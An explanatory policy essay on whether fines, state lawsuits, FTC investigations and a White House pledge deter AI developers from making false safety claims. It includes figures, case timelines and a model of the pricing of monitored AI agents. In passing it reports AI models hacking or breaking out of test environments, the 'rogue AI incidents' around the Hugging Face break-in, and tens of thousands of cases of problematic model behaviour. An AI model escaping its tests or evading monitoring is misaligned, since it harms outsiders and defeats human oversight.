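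Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. New York's maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million, less than eight minutes of revenue at that rate. Suppose a false statement about a model's safety let a company of that size launch a few weeks early and make an extra $100 million. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine, the company would still gain $99 million.

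| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Chance of a fine that would cancel a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | None; the fine is too small |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 | None; the fine is too small |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days | About 5% |

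A prosecutor could argue that a company broke California's law several times by repeating the claim in a system card, on a launch page and in an interview. But it would take 100 maximum fines to cancel the gain in this example. The American fines make more sense for failures that earn a company little, such as filing an incident report late. They are also a larger burden for smaller developers, since a company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes about 18 hours to earn $1 million.

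The EU's fines could change a large company's decision. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's yearly turnover would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter pace. But the law uses the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing company would pay much less than 3% of its current revenue. The European Commission has had the power to fine makers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began, and it does not appear to have fined any of them yet. That is unsurprising after four months, since the Commission took two years to fine X €120 million after opening a case under a different EU law, on online platforms.

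### Older laws with bigger bills

State consumer protection laws set a small fine for each violation but often no overall limit, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts eventually counted more than 240,000 deceptive communications at $1,250 each, for a total of about $302 million. A false sentence on a web page that millions of Californians read could in theory lead to a larger penalty.

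The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want up to $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). The same legal approach worked against Meta over social media and children, but reports of how much it raised differ widely. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) gives $942 million, while Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) puts a settlement at $16.7 billion. A chance of about 11% of paying even the lower figure would cancel out a $100 million gain.

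The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the main way the agency had recovered consumers' money in court. The FTC can order the company to stop, then seek penalties of about $53,000 per violation if the company breaks the order. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking an earlier order. The agency can also seek fines without a prior order if a company breaks certain rules, such as those on children's privacy. But a frontier developer that has never been under an FTC order can often expect its first false safety claim to lead mainly to lawyers' fees and embarrassment.

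### What a false claim can cost besides the fine

Losing the public's trust can cost a company a lot of money. If distrust reduced Anthropic's revenue by 1% for a year, the company would lose about $680 million at the third quarter's pace. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it filed confidentially in June to sell shares, so a 1% fall would have cost its owners $8.5 billion. A court order that delayed a new model could also cost far more than New York's fine, especially if a rival launched in the meantime.

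There is good evidence that markets punish some kinds of lying heavily. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misreporting their finances. They estimated that the companies lost about seven and a half times as much through damage to their reputations as through all legal penalties combined.

Whether a false claim about AI safety damages a company's reputation depends on whom the claim hurts. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies accused of breaking environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, with little further loss from damage to their reputations. This is probably because customers and investors stop dealing with a company that cheats them but are less bothered by harm to outsiders. A bank that bought an AI agent because of a false claim about monitoring would be angry. A false claim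 about the risk of a model attacking a power grid mostly endangers people who aren't the company's customers, so customers and investors may react little until an attack happens.

Penalties can also fall on the wrong people. Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the executive who approved the claim may have collected a bonus and left. Florida has named Sam Altman personally as a defendant alongside OpenAI. Investigations also take up executives' time and force the company to hand over private messages. These burdens are hard to quantify, but they begin well before a judge rules.

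### How far each case has got

| Enforcer | Began | Main subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 state attorneys general | June 2026 | How OpenAI treats users and their data | New York's subpoena in June |
| Florida | June 2026 | False safety claims about ChatGPT and harm to users | Request for a temporary injunction in September |
| FTC | Summer 2026 | Possible deception and harm to consumers by several AI companies | Demands for documents in October |
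| 15 states, led by Iowa | August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | Demand for information from OpenAI in August |
| Eight states | October 2026 | False safety claims, harm to children and unsafe testing | Complaints in eight state courts |

The inquiry by 42 attorneys general became public days after OpenAI's confidential IPO filing. According to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), New York demanded records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, the company's models and its internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating. The company has since ruled out selling shares in 2026, but it gave safety as the reason, so the delay can't fairly be attributed to the inquiry.

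Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI of negligence and of having "fraudulently misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT". A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). By then, three months had passed, and the two sides had mostly argued about which court should hear the case.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. A company that expected such an order would have a much stronger reason to tell the truth than one that expected a $1 million fine. But the order is also much harder to win than a fine, and the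 court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

Uthmeier's motion cites Axios reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by AI models, while the public knew of only dozens (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The gap suggests that *p*, the chance of exposure, is low for anything that happens inside a company's own tests. However, most of the cases investigated so far are not known to have caused real harm, and an undisclosed incident does not make a company's public statement false.

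The eight states filed separately on 14 October, though they share lawyers and large passages of text. Their main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety while its products did harm. The states point to dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and violence, and an app rating that presented ChatGPT as suitable for children of 12 or 13. They also say OpenAI never fulfilled a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

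The states are suing separately, so each can put its case to a local jury. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the states want fines, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds particular safeguards. Nine state courts, including Florida's, may now consider many of the same claims. One court could accept an argument that another rejects, so OpenAI could win in some states and lose in others.

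### What the FTC has asked for

The FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed the investigation on 30 September (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each.

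A civil investigative demand works like a subpoena. The FTC can use one to obtain documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and can ask a federal judge to enforce it. Curi reports that the agency wants records of security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, along with the companies' marketing, and plans to make top executives testify. Requesting both the records and the marketing is a sensible way to check safety claims, because investigators can compare an advertisement with the incident log for the same month.

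Internal emails could be just as useful. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that The New York Times obtained some showing that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pressed for faster testing. A newspaper depends on what its sources leak, but the FTC can demand the rest of the conversation, including any message in which an executive explained why the company went ahead.

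The FTC also intends to ask METR for information, according to a CBS report cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). METR has read unredacted reports the public has not seen, so its records might show that a company knew more than it published. Those records could help the FTC, but asking for them could also make companies more reluctant to give evaluators access. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies to give evaluators access, as Amodei has proposed.

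### Who would judge a technical claim?

For the 2026 financial year, the FTC asked Congress for about $384 million and 1,100 staff. Anthropic takes in that much in about two days. The agency's staff must also deal with scams, mergers and unfair competition across the American economy, and only a few of them could judge whether a monitoring system works. The EU's AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but they cover the whole AI Act, from research policy to rules for general-purpose models. New York's new office can charge large developers for its costs, which should protect it from the state's budget disputes, but it will still have to compete with those developers for experts.

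The amount of evidence is a problem even for a well-staffed agency. When Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests in July, it had 141,006 runs to check. At five minutes per run, one investigator would need more than six years to check them all.

A random sample would be quicker. If investigators read 300 runs and found no undisclosed incident, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the runs contained one. That would be enough to test a claim such as "our models rarely break the rules", but not "our models have never broken out", since 1% of 141,006 runs is about 1,400. Agencies could use AI to search the rest, but they would need to know how many incidents it missed.

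The EU has the broadest powers to investigate. The Commission can demand documents, and if those are not enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code and fine a company that refuses. The FTC can also hire experts, but it usually relies on documents and testimony. An expert who can run the model is more likely to find a fault that the company missed.

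State attorneys general can also subpoena records, but companies may respond late or incompletely. California says OpenAI obstructed its investigation before the state sued in November. A company with a large legal budget can argue over the meaning of each request, and an agency with few technical staff may not know what to ask for next. Companies know this, so they, like regulators, estimate a lower chance of exposure.

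### The White House pledge

On 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, President Trump signed a voluntary agreement with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an "independent external auditor" to check whether the controls work, and set up board committees to assess the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The agreement would probably change the most at Meta and xAI, which scored far below Anthropic and OpenAI in the AI Safety Index.

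Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He said he would soon name somebody to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would monitor it. Duball reported that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* states that the agreement is not legally enforceable. The agreement does leave open the possibility of turning the promises into law.

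Existing law could still give the pledge some force. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. California could enforce the promise itself if the company wrote it into its safety framework, which the company would then have to follow. The promise of an outside auditor is fairly easy to check, though "independent" leaves room for argument. "Robust" is much vaguer, and a company's lawyers would probably call it puffery.

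Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the agreement tries to balance innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Jia's concern is reasonable, because a company can currently drop the pledge without paying a penalty. The pledge may be most useful as a public standard to which journalists, investors and Congress can hold companies.

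### Fast, slow and sometimes off target

AI companies have more reason to expect regulators to challenge their safety claims than they did a year ago. The FTC demanded documents about three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and California sued about a month later. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, while California's is a Democrat, so a company cannot count on one party to protect it. Private plaintiffs have also filed dozens of cases against OpenAI, including a class action over the break-in.

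Cases take much longer to finish than to start. The states' earlier campaign against Meta, which 42 attorneys general joined, began in 2023 and led to a settlement in August 2026. If the October lawsuits take as long, OpenAI could release about ten more major models before they end, based on the usual gap between launches. Delay also weakens the penalty, because for a company that could earn 10% a year on its money, a fine paid in three years effectively costs about a quarter less than the same fine paid today.

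Politics might weaken or distort enforcement. On the day he signed the pledge, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI's development. He left the FTC out of his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors. But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which in October announced that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. Close ties to the White House could help the FTC act quickly, but could also lead it to favour companies that please the president. The investigation so far covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is mildly reassuring.

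Another criticism is that the state lawsuits focus on the wrong claims. Most of the accusations concern what ChatGPT says to its users, and the strongest evidence is likely to be chat logs and medical advice. Only one of Arizona's five counts is mainly about OpenAI's tests. It accuses the company of failing to secure its test environments and hiding the resulting hacking incidents. Iowa brings a separate count over how autonomous agents were tested. A company that lost on the other counts would learn to be careful about calling a chatbot safe for teenagers, but not necessarily about rating a model's alignment risk "very low".

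The states have good reasons to begin with harm to children, although the criticism about the balance of the cases is fair. Parents can testify about the harm, and a jury can read a chat log without understanding how a model works. Starting with the clearest evidence makes a win more likely, and a large penalty for one kind of false claim would make executives more careful about others. The Arizona and Iowa counts could also bring internal test records into court, which would help outsiders judge claims that only the company can check today.

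### What honest companies lose

Weak penalties hurt honest companies by making their statements less believable. Suppose a business will pay $100 a month for an AI agent that its maker monitors properly but only $60 for an unmonitored one. Monitoring costs the maker $25 per customer. Every company claims to monitor its agents, half of them are lying, and customers cannot tell which, so they pay $80.

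The honest company keeps $55 after paying for its monitoring, while a liar keeps the full $80. The honest company would keep more, $60, if it dropped the monitoring and admitted doing so. It could add detail to its launch page, but a liar could copy that for free.

An expected penalty of more than $25 per customer would make lying less profitable than monitoring. Customers could then believe the claim and pay $100, leaving the honest company with $75. In this example, the honest company gains $20 per customer from a penalty it never has to pay. A careful developer therefore has a selfish reason to support larger fines and better-funded regulators, as long as it trusts the regulators to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

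It also matters which companies enforcers pursue. Florida and the eight states have all sued OpenAI, which has more users than most of its rivals and has published a lot about its own failures. If smaller or more secretive companies can make similar claims with little risk, customers have little reason to believe any of them, even the honest ones.

An honest company can partly solve the problem by setting its own penalty. For example, it could promise in its contracts to refund three months of fees if its monitor is off for more than a day, and let customers' auditors inspect the logs. The promise would cost little if the monitor works and a great deal if it doesn't, so a company making false claims about its monitor would be reluctant to copy it. Large customers such as banks could insist on such terms without waiting for a new law. But the refund would go to the customer, so a third party,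 such as a hospital that the unmonitored agent had hacked, would get nothing.
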